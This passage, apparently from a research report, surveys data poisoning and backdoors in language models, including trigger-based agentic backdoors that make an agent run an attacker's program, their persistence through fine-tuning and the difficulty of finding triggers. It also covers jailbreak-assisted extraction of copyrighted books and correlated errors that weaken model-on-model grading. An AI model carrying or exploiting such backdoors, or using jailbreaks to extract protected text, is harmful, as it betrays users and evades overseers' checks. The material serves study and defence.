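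Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise. The team added the trigger to 300 test passages and measured how much it raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's continuations. Text was already noticeably worse at an increase of 50. The increase was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

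The 250 documents contain about 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. Their share of a dataset with $D$ tokens is

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{D}$$

which gives 0.007% for the smallest dataset and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed 0.007% every time, the largest dataset would have required about 10,800 documents. A bigger dataset therefore gives no extra protection against this attack. It may even make the attack easier, since it takes in more of the web and offers more places to plant the same 250 documents.

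It isn't fully clear why the number stays constant. Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned text, because the attack needed more poisoned documents when they put many in each step. Another plausible reason is that an odd trigger phrase almost never occurs in ordinary text, so extra clean documents contain little to contradict what the model has learned about it.

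The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than the percentage for triggers that made a model switch from English to German or answer harmful requests. The team planted the second behaviour during fine-tuning, and raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, argues that the main obstacle for attackers was never the number of documents but getting any into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that is for somebody who posts comments under other people's web pages. In a sample of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. The team swapped real comments for planted text in their own copies of pages, then ran these through the tools that the makers of an open dataset use to extract and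 filter text. The planted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of what remained got past the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. Their estimate covers only one set of filters, and companies may use stricter ones or leave out comments.

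### Does the backdoor survive later training?

A model that writes gibberish is a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Souly and colleagues' result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data.

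Earlier evidence on whether planted behaviours survive later training was mixed. Zhang and colleagues planted four behaviours in models of up to 7 billion parameters, using 0.1% of the training data for each. Three still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning and safety training: writing gibberish, repeating the contents of a private prompt, and favouring a chosen product or false fact. Safety training overwrote the fourth, which was answering harmful requests after a trigger.

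Graf and colleagues found that later training removed most of a planted preference for one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, their largest base model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning on clean data, the difference fell to under 3 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, so the tuning seemed to remove more of the preference from larger models.

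Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite for a much more harmful behaviour, in which an agent downloads and runs an attacker's program whenever a trigger is present. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The table shows the share of test requests for which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

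| Parameters | Trigger: an ordinary kind of file path | Trigger: a rare string of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file path is the more worrying trigger because it can appear in a user's own request without further action by the attacker. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

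Different measurements may explain part of the disagreement. Graf's team measured an average shift in preference, while Hu's team counted a request as a success if at least one of 32 results was bad. Hu and colleagues also suggest that clean training can teach an agent to use its tools without correcting what it learned about the trigger in pretraining.

Their attack needed far more poison than the gibberish attack, about 500,000 short documents. They also tried 2,500 documents, which contain roughly as much text as the 250 longer ones that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. In a single run with the 4-billion-parameter model, the rare string then worked on only 1.4% of requests. All three models saw the same amount of data, so the experiment can't show whether harmful actions also require a constant number of poisoned documents. Leading models are orders of magnitude larger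 than any of these.

### What products inherit

Someone who adapts a poisoned base model may inherit its backdoor. Gu and colleagues had already shown this in 2017. They took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary pictures but 61.6% on pictures with a yellow square, the backdoor's trigger. In a network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, the square lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. Retraining had not changed the earlier layers, which contained the neurons that responded to the square.

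Fine-tuning a language model often removes a backdoor if the attacker did not design it to last. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning backdoored models on programming and mathematics. Two ordinary backdoors kept less than 30% of their effect, and often none in larger models. A third, designed to last, kept 99% to 100%. Updating all of the model's parameters without any examples from the original task reduced that backdoor's success rate to 67%, but also made the model worse at the task. Freezing some of the parameters preserved both the skill and the backdoor. This is a problem for businesses, which usually want to keep the base model's abilities.

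Clean training seems to work best when it targets the behaviour the attacker planted. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean human preferences about harmless answers deactivated a backdoor for harmful ones. Training on an unrelated task is less reliable. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that a backdoor for leaking hidden instructions still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on news classification. The model's accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so the usual accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor.

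An attacker who publishes a base model can plant a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes an attack on models that control robots, in which the attacker puts the backdoor into the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes least. After the model was fine-tuned on clean data, the attack's success rate was 92% to 95% in simulation and 80% on real-world tasks. An earlier method's success rate was 32% to 39%. The attacker must control the model itself, so someone who can only plant text on the web could not carry out this attack.

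### Searching for an unknown trigger

Poisoned examples can look ordinary, which makes them hard to filter out. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones and tested four kinds of filter, but most of the filter settings caught none of the poisoned ones. *TraceGuard* (2026) had more success with captioned images. It looks for patterns that many examples share, and it suppressed a variety of attacks, though its developers list attackers who adapt to the filter as an important limitation. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of planted claims.

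Defenders can instead inspect the finished model. In February 2026, Microsoft announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner has the model generate text freely, on the assumption that memorised poison will appear in the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than by a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the trigger.

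*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 800 models with fine-tuned backdoors, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Three automated searches of the kind used to find jailbreaks never recovered a trigger, and found general jailbreaks instead. Testing about 24,000 candidate triggers and ranking them by how often they caused the bad behaviour found the real trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but only because the team had included it among the candidates. A defender could try every token in a vocabulary of 50,000, but not all of the roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible five-token phrases.

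*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) avoids this search by looking for traces of the trigger in the weights, without running the model. The method correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed on models trained to evade it, although their weights still contained traces of the trigger.

### Is "traditional" the right label?

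Data poisoning is an amplified risk. IBM's label fits the mechanism, which has barely changed since the yellow square, but it understates the size of the risk. Outsiders can now influence the training data, larger datasets don't dilute at least the simple attacks, and fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove the poisoning from products built on a poisoned model. Poisoning is also harder to correct, because a developer who can't find the trigger may have to retrain the base model from scratch. The evidence concerns what attackers could do, and it is much stronger for attacks that make a model produce gibberish than for attacks that cause harmful actions in models as large as the leading ones.

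## Leakage of memorised training data

Poisoning gets an attacker's material into a model. Training data can also come out again, and it may include private records or copyrighted books.

Single-task networks leaked fairly little. In membership inference, an attacker already has a record, such as a patient's file, and tries to learn whether the developers trained on it. If they trained only on people with a certain disease, finding out that a patient's file was included reveals that the patient has the disease. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, trained "shadow models" that imitated the network under attack. They knew which records each shadow model had learned from, so they could label its outputs "in" or "out" and train another classifier to tell the two apart. That classifier also worked on the original network. *Privacy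 Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) mostly uses a simpler method that had proved almost as accurate, which is to guess "in" whenever the network is very confident.

Model inversion produces a likeness of a person rather than a yes-or-no answer. The attacker starts with a blank image and repeatedly adjusts it until a face-recognition network identifies it as that person with high confidence. The result is usually a blurred composite of the features the network associates with that person's name, not a photograph from the training set.

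Both attacks infer information about the training data from labels and scores, because a classifier outputs nothing else. A language model outputs text, so it can reproduce a passage from its training data. Researchers use "memorisation" to mean that a model's weights encode a particular piece of training data, and "extraction" to mean that somebody gets the model to reproduce it, which never happens with some memorised text.

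Image generators also leak memorised training data. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) found in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that diffusion models, the kind behind Stable Diffusion, memorised more of their training images than GANs, an older kind of generator. Diffusion models learn by reconstructing the training images, whereas the part of a GAN that makes pictures never receives them.

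### The probability of reciting a passage

In the usual test, researchers give a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and check whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. They normally have it choose the likeliest token at every step, so each passage gets a single yes or no. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, however, and a user can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure the probability $q$ that one sample reproduces the passage. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a 91% chance, $q$ is $0.91^{50}$, or just under 1%. The formula for repeated jailbreak attempts also gives the chance that at least one of $n$ samples reproduces the passage:

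$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.01$, a single sample will almost certainly fail, but 230 samples give $1 - 0.99^{230}$, or about 90%.

The formula is more reliable here because every sample is a fresh draw from the same probabilities. Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results matched the formula.

A yes-or-no test of whether a model reproduces a passage when it always picks its most likely next token can miss memorised text. A model with 12 billion parameters matched one passage for 36 tokens and then went wrong, because the correct next token was only its second choice. With random sampling, it reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average. If the passage contained a credit card number, the attacker could check each result elsewhere and would need only one success.

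### What makes a model memorise

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) provides the classic measurements of memorisation. It tested the GPT-Neo models, which had at most 6 billion parameters and publicly available training data. Its main sample deliberately included many repeated passages, so the percentages are useful for comparisons but don't measure the share of all training data that a model memorises.

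Larger models memorised more, with each tenfold increase in size raising the share of passages they reproduced by about 19 percentage points. The models seldom reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, but often reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times. The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450, so a test with short prompts can miss much of what a model has memorised.

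Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation, though Carlini and colleagues found that models still memorised some passages that appeared only a few times. Another defence, differential privacy, limits how much any one training example can change the model. It protects a record that occurs once but not a text that occurs hundreds of times, and it makes training more expensive and the model less useful.

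### Books from commercial models

Developers of commercial models train them not to recite copyrighted text, and also filter their output. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026) tested these safeguards by trying to extract thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States, from four models. As a control, they also tried to extract a novel published after the models' training data ended. They supplied only a few opening words of each book, and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that came out in the right order.

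Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books. Two of these, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, are in copyright. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter*.

| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
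| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after a jailbreak, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The other two models complied without one. The team used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models.

Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less, although even 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* was about 3,700 words. The team mostly chose books that an open-weight model was already known to have memorised, so a typical book would presumably yield less. The attempt failed on all four models for the control and for one of the thirteen books, *The Duchess War*. All four models are now old, so these results can't show how much text a current model would reproduce.

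In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. They then tested the models on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the longest verbatim passage from any of the models was over 460 words. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, so they must have learned that text during pretraining.

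Liu and colleagues report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. The share recovered from each book correlated at 0.90 or more between the three companies' models, which suggests that the companies trained them on many of the same books.

### Comparing with text the model never saw

Output that matches a book doesn't prove that a model memorised it, because a good language model can also predict text that was not in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. They asked a model to repeat passages that were in the prompt. It correctly repeated 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages written later. Someone who tested only the passages from the training data might have concluded that the model had memorised most of them.

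They propose always running the same test on comparable text from after the model's training. Each passage gets a score, such as its probability $q$. For a passage $s$ and $N$ unseen passages, they calculate

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen passages scoring at least as high as } s}{N+1}$$

and claim memorisation only if $\hat{p}(s)$ is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance. With 5,000 unseen passages, a passage that outscores all of them gets 1/5,001, or about 0.02%.

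Longer matches are stronger evidence of memorisation. On Wikipedia articles from its training data, the open model OLMo 2 completed 7.5% of passages correctly when the missing part was ten tokens long. It also completed 1.8% of passages from unseen articles, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. With 50 missing tokens, the rates were 0.74% for training articles and 0.04% for unseen ones.

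The figure of 85–90% counts every match of five words or more, pooled over 100 generated versions of each excerpt. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (September 2026), Cooper objected that many of these matches might be coincidences. The prompts also summarised the book's own passages, so a model could rebuild a short phrase from words in the prompt. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported share was 20% to 51% even though no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. Cooper, who also worked on the January study of commercial models, accepts that the longest passages are genuine extraction.

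The current version of the fine-tuning study gives the lengths of the matches. When the fine-tuning data came from a different author, matches covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in matches of 50 words or more. Long matches therefore covered roughly

$$0.485 \times 0.056 \approx 2.7\%$$

of the average book. There were striking exceptions, such as *Coraline*, where long matches from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of the text.

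Liu and colleagues also compared each book with text generated for unrelated books, and found that chance matches covered 11.1%. That is far below 48.5%, but the prompts for this comparison summarised the wrong book, so it can't measure how much a summary of the right book reveals. The study is good evidence that fine-tuning can expose long memorised passages, but not that it can recover most of a typical book. The January study is more convincing because it ignored short matches and its control failed, as it should have.

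Comparison with unseen text can also reveal memorisation that nobody could exploit. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a 2025 novel by the same author, which served as the unseen text. By this standard, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the older book. But only 12.3% was in passages that an attacker could expect to extract word for word within 100,000 attempts. The hardest memorised passage to extract would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, or about 95 billion years at a thousand attempts per second.

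### Harm to authors and to private persons

The evidence of leakage is strongest for copyrighted books, and the legal consequences are still unsettled. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. Lemley used to represent AI companies in some of them. Most concern the use of copyrighted works for training, but courts have also begun to consider whether a model contains a copy of a work. In November 2025, a German court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while a British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of the photographs it was trained on. American courts have not yet decided this question. If a model legally contains a copy of a work, anyone who downloads its weights makes another copy, even if nobody prompts the model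 for the text.

The probability $q$ could matter in court. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where extraction is straightforward. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the relevant figure would then be closer to the 12.3% than the 68.5%. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, consider the broader view that any chance of producing a work, however small, makes a model a copy. The problem with that view is that it would make a machine that can output any possible text a copy of every book.

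There is much less evidence that authors lose sales because models leak their books. Extracting a nearly complete *Harry Potter* from Claude cost about $120, far more than buying the book. Cooper estimates that the fine-tuning experiments cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or about $140 per book. They produced scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without owning the book. The risk to authors has still grown, because earlier single-task classifiers could not reproduce a chapter at all.

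Leaks could do more harm to private individuals, whose passport and card numbers are in at least one large public dataset. Unlike a bestseller, which appears many times on the web, a private phone number may appear only once or twice. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) points out that memorising such a rare detail is a more serious privacy problem than memorising a common word. However, models are less likely to memorise text that is rarely repeated.

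*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. Each model received the 100 tokens preceding an email address or phone number in its training data. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. In most of these cases, the prompt already contained much of the answer, such as the person's name or a fax number that differed by a digit or two. Without such prompts, the success rate fell to almost zero. A person with the same clues could often guess the address too, though a correct guess can still be unwelcome.

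Luo and colleagues tried eight methods of membership inference, and all did little better than chance. IBM's atlas lists membership inference as a risk that foundation models amplify, but for language models the risk seems to have shrunk, perhaps because they train on so much text that no single record stands out.

These results may not hold for the leading models, which are much larger and might memorise more. Leakage from those models is hard to measure because models also invent plausible personal details. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), which tests seven models on a public collection of company emails, counts an address or phone number as leaked only if it matches one in the training data. Outsiders can't make that check for most commercial models because the companies keep the training data secret.

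## Faults shared by everything built on the same models

Language models from different companies have memorised many of the same books and make many of the same mistakes. The main danger of homogenization is that products that rely on the same or similar models can fail together.

Networks that developers train separately tend to fail on partly different cases, because each learns from different examples. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse what happens when developers share the data instead. Suppose that one in 10,000 qualified job applicants has some unusual background, and that a training set covers 10,000 applicants picked at random (the numbers are invented). The chance that none of them has this background is

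$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 37\%$$

If a shared training set contains no examples from some group, every model trained on it may reject qualified people in that group, because the data contains no evidence that they are qualified. If three developers each collected their own set independently, and each set had a 37% chance of lacking the group, the chance that all three lacked it would be $0.37^3$, or about 5%. Retraining on the shared set from a different random starting point can correct errors that depend on chance during training, but it can't supply missing examples.

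Many developers trained earlier networks on ImageNet, so those networks were not fully independent. Products built on one foundation model share its training data and usually also most of its weights.

### Measuring joint failure

The usual comparison is with farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. Computer security researchers were using this comparison long before Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without such a disaster. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a program that ranks them more accurately.

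If both firms use the program, the one that hires second gets the program's second choice. If each firm makes its own ranking and they put different people first, the second firm still gets its own first choice, who under the paper's assumptions is better on average than any ranking's second choice. Two independent rankings can therefore lead to better hires than one slightly more accurate ranking used twice. Each firm still has a reason to use the program whatever the other does, because part of the harm falls on its competitor. Sharing the program leads to worse hires only if its advantage in accuracy over the firms' own rankings is small enough, since a perfect ranking would give the best possible hires.

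Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people being judged instead of the firms. For $k$ systems, their measure is

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{P(\text{system 1 fails}) \times \dots \times P(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}$$

The ratio is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose three employers' systems each reject 10% of applicants. If the systems are independent, all three reject the same person 0.1% of the time, or 10 people in 10,000. If they are identical, all three reject the same 10%, or 1,000 people, and the ratio is 100. Each system's own rejection rate is the same in both cases, so testing one system at a time can't distinguish them.

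The team then tested whether sharing components raises this ratio. Sharing training data generally did, although the error rates hardly changed. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. When the team trained image models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, the models trained from scratch were more likely to fail on the same people than those built on CLIP. The team suspects that the models trained from scratch all picked up quirks of the small celebrity dataset, and that CLIP's broader training helped the others avoid these quirks.

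Products also failed together more often when developers kept the foundation model's weights fixed and trained only a final layer than when they fine-tuned all the weights. A shared base model therefore makes joint failure possible, but products built on one don't necessarily fail together more often than separate networks trained on the same small dataset.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

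Using another company's model doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with four choices, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, mostly with ten choices, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

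Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture more often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

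Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found similar agreement in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were known. The correlation between each pair of models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. It barely changed when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so it doesn't show how correlated people's errors would have been on these questions.

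People who rely on these models might start to make more similar errors. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The test was too small to rule out a modest influence, and Metaculus users are unusually good forecasters who have little reason to copy a less accurate model.

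### How many opinions a group of models is worth

Averaging many forecasts works because independent errors partly cancel. If $N$ forecasters have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)$$

With independent forecasters it would be $\sigma^2/N$. The group is therefore worth as much as

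$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. As $N$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a million forecasters count as two.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), copies of a small Llama model bet play money on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time. Using up to 40 copies didn't help.

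The correlation was 0.40 for models from four different families. Ten different models with that correlation would count as about 2.2 independent forecasters, though the team measured only four families, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports much the same number for nine larger models from seven families, which were tested on classifying whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The table applies the formula to all three studies.

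| Group | Error correlation | Models | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.70 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Different small models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Three commercial models (Spiro) | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 |

Some of the similarity comes from adaptation after pretraining. When developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give answers that raters preferred, the correlation between its copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80, and for a 70-billion-parameter model it rose from 0.47 to 0.75. Begin and colleagues suggest that this training pushes every copy towards the same preferred answer. Their questions were about common misconceptions, which may exaggerate all of these correlations.

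### Hiring

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each of 20 employers interviewed the quarter of applicants that a language model rated highest. If the employers had chosen at random, $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none, though some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

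When employers use the same model, some people may get fewer interviews, but the total number of people hired doesn't necessarily fall. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten won't get one however the employers choose. An employer whose first choice has taken another job hires the next person on the list, even if every employer has the same list. Using different algorithms doesn't protect everyone, since a candidate whom every employer ranks second can still end up without a job.

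When Kim and colleagues fixed the number of jobs, applicants who were hired got employers they liked better if all the employers used the same model, because the favourites received several offers and could choose. With a shared model, applying to 30 employers instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times when employers chose at random, so people with less time to apply were at less of a disadvantage. But employers sharing a model missed more of the best candidates. Hedden and Raghavan accept that losing independent opinions is a real drawback, though they think a single system that combined many algorithms could avoid it, if anyone could build one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

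These arguments assume a fixed number of places. A fraud check can pass any number of honest customers, so if every bank's system wrongly flags the same person, nobody else gains the account that person loses. Joint failure is a much clearer harm in such cases.

### Checking one model with another

Developers often have one model grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. If both models would give the same wrong answer, the grader marks it correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine graders on 39 models. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the study controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice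 version of the test (51% against 41%).

A panel of model graders improves accuracy less than its size suggests. In Kohli's main test, the majority vote of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted if the models' errors were independent. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Some of the strongest correlations were between models from different companies, such as Claude and Gemini.

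Kohli estimated that groups of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same material. A second model can still catch some of the first one's mistakes, but its agreement with the first is weak evidence that an answer is right.

### One weakness, many products

Attackers can exploit shared faults. Suppose, for illustration, that each attack has a 10% chance of working on each of 100 products. On average it works on ten of them, whether or not the products share a model. But if they share one and behave identically, each attack works on all 100 or on none. An attacker can test attacks privately and find one that works on all 100 after ten attempts on average. If the products were unrelated, the best of ten attacks would typically work on about 15.

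Products built on the same model share some faults but not all, because they add different filters and instructions. Evidence of shared faults includes image patterns that transfer between encoders, backdoors that survive fine-tuning and books that several models have memorised.

Software written with AI may also become more alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that in Kaggle data-science contests, coding assistants appeared to standardise programmers' style and implementation but not their general approach to a problem. Similar code is a security problem only if the shared habits are unsafe.

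### Does agreement prove a shared fault?

Accurate models have to agree on a great deal. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on whether they succeed 82% of the time. Most studies of correlated errors allow for this. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that many don't allow for some questions being harder than others. (Garg also worked on the study of 350 models, and Raghavan on the original hiring model.)

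The three systems that each reject 10% of applicants show how much this can matter. Treat every rejection as an error, and suppose that 80% of applicants are easy cases that no system gets wrong. On the other 20%, each system is wrong half the time, independently of the others. All three then fail the same person

$$0.2 \times 0.5^3 = 2.5\%$$

of the time, which is 25 times the expected 0.1%. The correlation between two systems' errors is 0.44, higher than the 0.40 for different small language models. Yet the systems have nothing in common except that they find the same cases hard.

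Jo and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question from the models' answers. In their baseline, the probability that model $j$ gets item $i$ right is

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how much ability matters for it, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. When they added difficulty to the baseline, much of the excess agreement in the data that Kim and colleagues had used disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

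This doesn't settle the matter, because when all the models get a question wrong, they may share a fault or the question may just be hard. OpenAI's models seemed almost independent when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but looked alike again once other companies' models were included. A flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. On one of the two datasets, the team could not tell whether the models shared faults or the questions were just hard. On the other, which included many open models, the groups of similar models corresponded to developers and model families, and the team concluded that some real homogenization remained.

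Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about each item. Difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in the main test. Dividing the items more finely by difficulty still left between 66% and 87% unexplained, depending on the dataset. This is fairly good evidence of shared faults, although an item can be easy for people and hard for every model.

The cause of the correlation makes little difference to someone who relies on a panel, since ten systems with a correlation of 0.44 count as about two independent votes. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because building models from different data might remove a shared blind spot but won't help when systems fail together because the question is hard.

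Homogenization is best described as an amplified risk, because 700 companies already used the same hiring vendor, HireVue, before ChatGPT. Foundation models have extended this kind of dependence to many unrelated tasks, but none of these studies measures whether today's products fail together more often than products did in 2015.

### One repair for every product

Sharing a model can also make faults easier to fix. A company that runs the model itself can correct a fault once for all its customers. Separate networks would each need a repair, and some owners might never learn of the problem. Bommasani and colleagues note that improvements to shared datasets and models have had widespread benefits, as when BERT improved results across language tasks. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination in hiring may be easier to find and remove when it comes from one algorithm than when it results from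 many algorithms and the order in which employers hire.

This works only if somebody notices the fault and the developer can fix it without causing another, because a bad update also reaches every customer. With downloaded models, the owner of each copy has to install the fix, and anyone who fine-tuned the old version may have to fine-tune the new one too.

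## Telling machine output from human output

A foundation model can do harm without any fault, attack or leak, because people may mistake its output for a person's writing, a real voice or a photograph.

### Faces came first

Before foundation models, the most convincing fakes were faces. Developers made many of them with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates pictures and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. A GAN trained on portraits could generate only new faces. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) describes GANs as hard to train and unable to generalise beyond their training examples. Face swaps required footage of the person and someone who could use the software.

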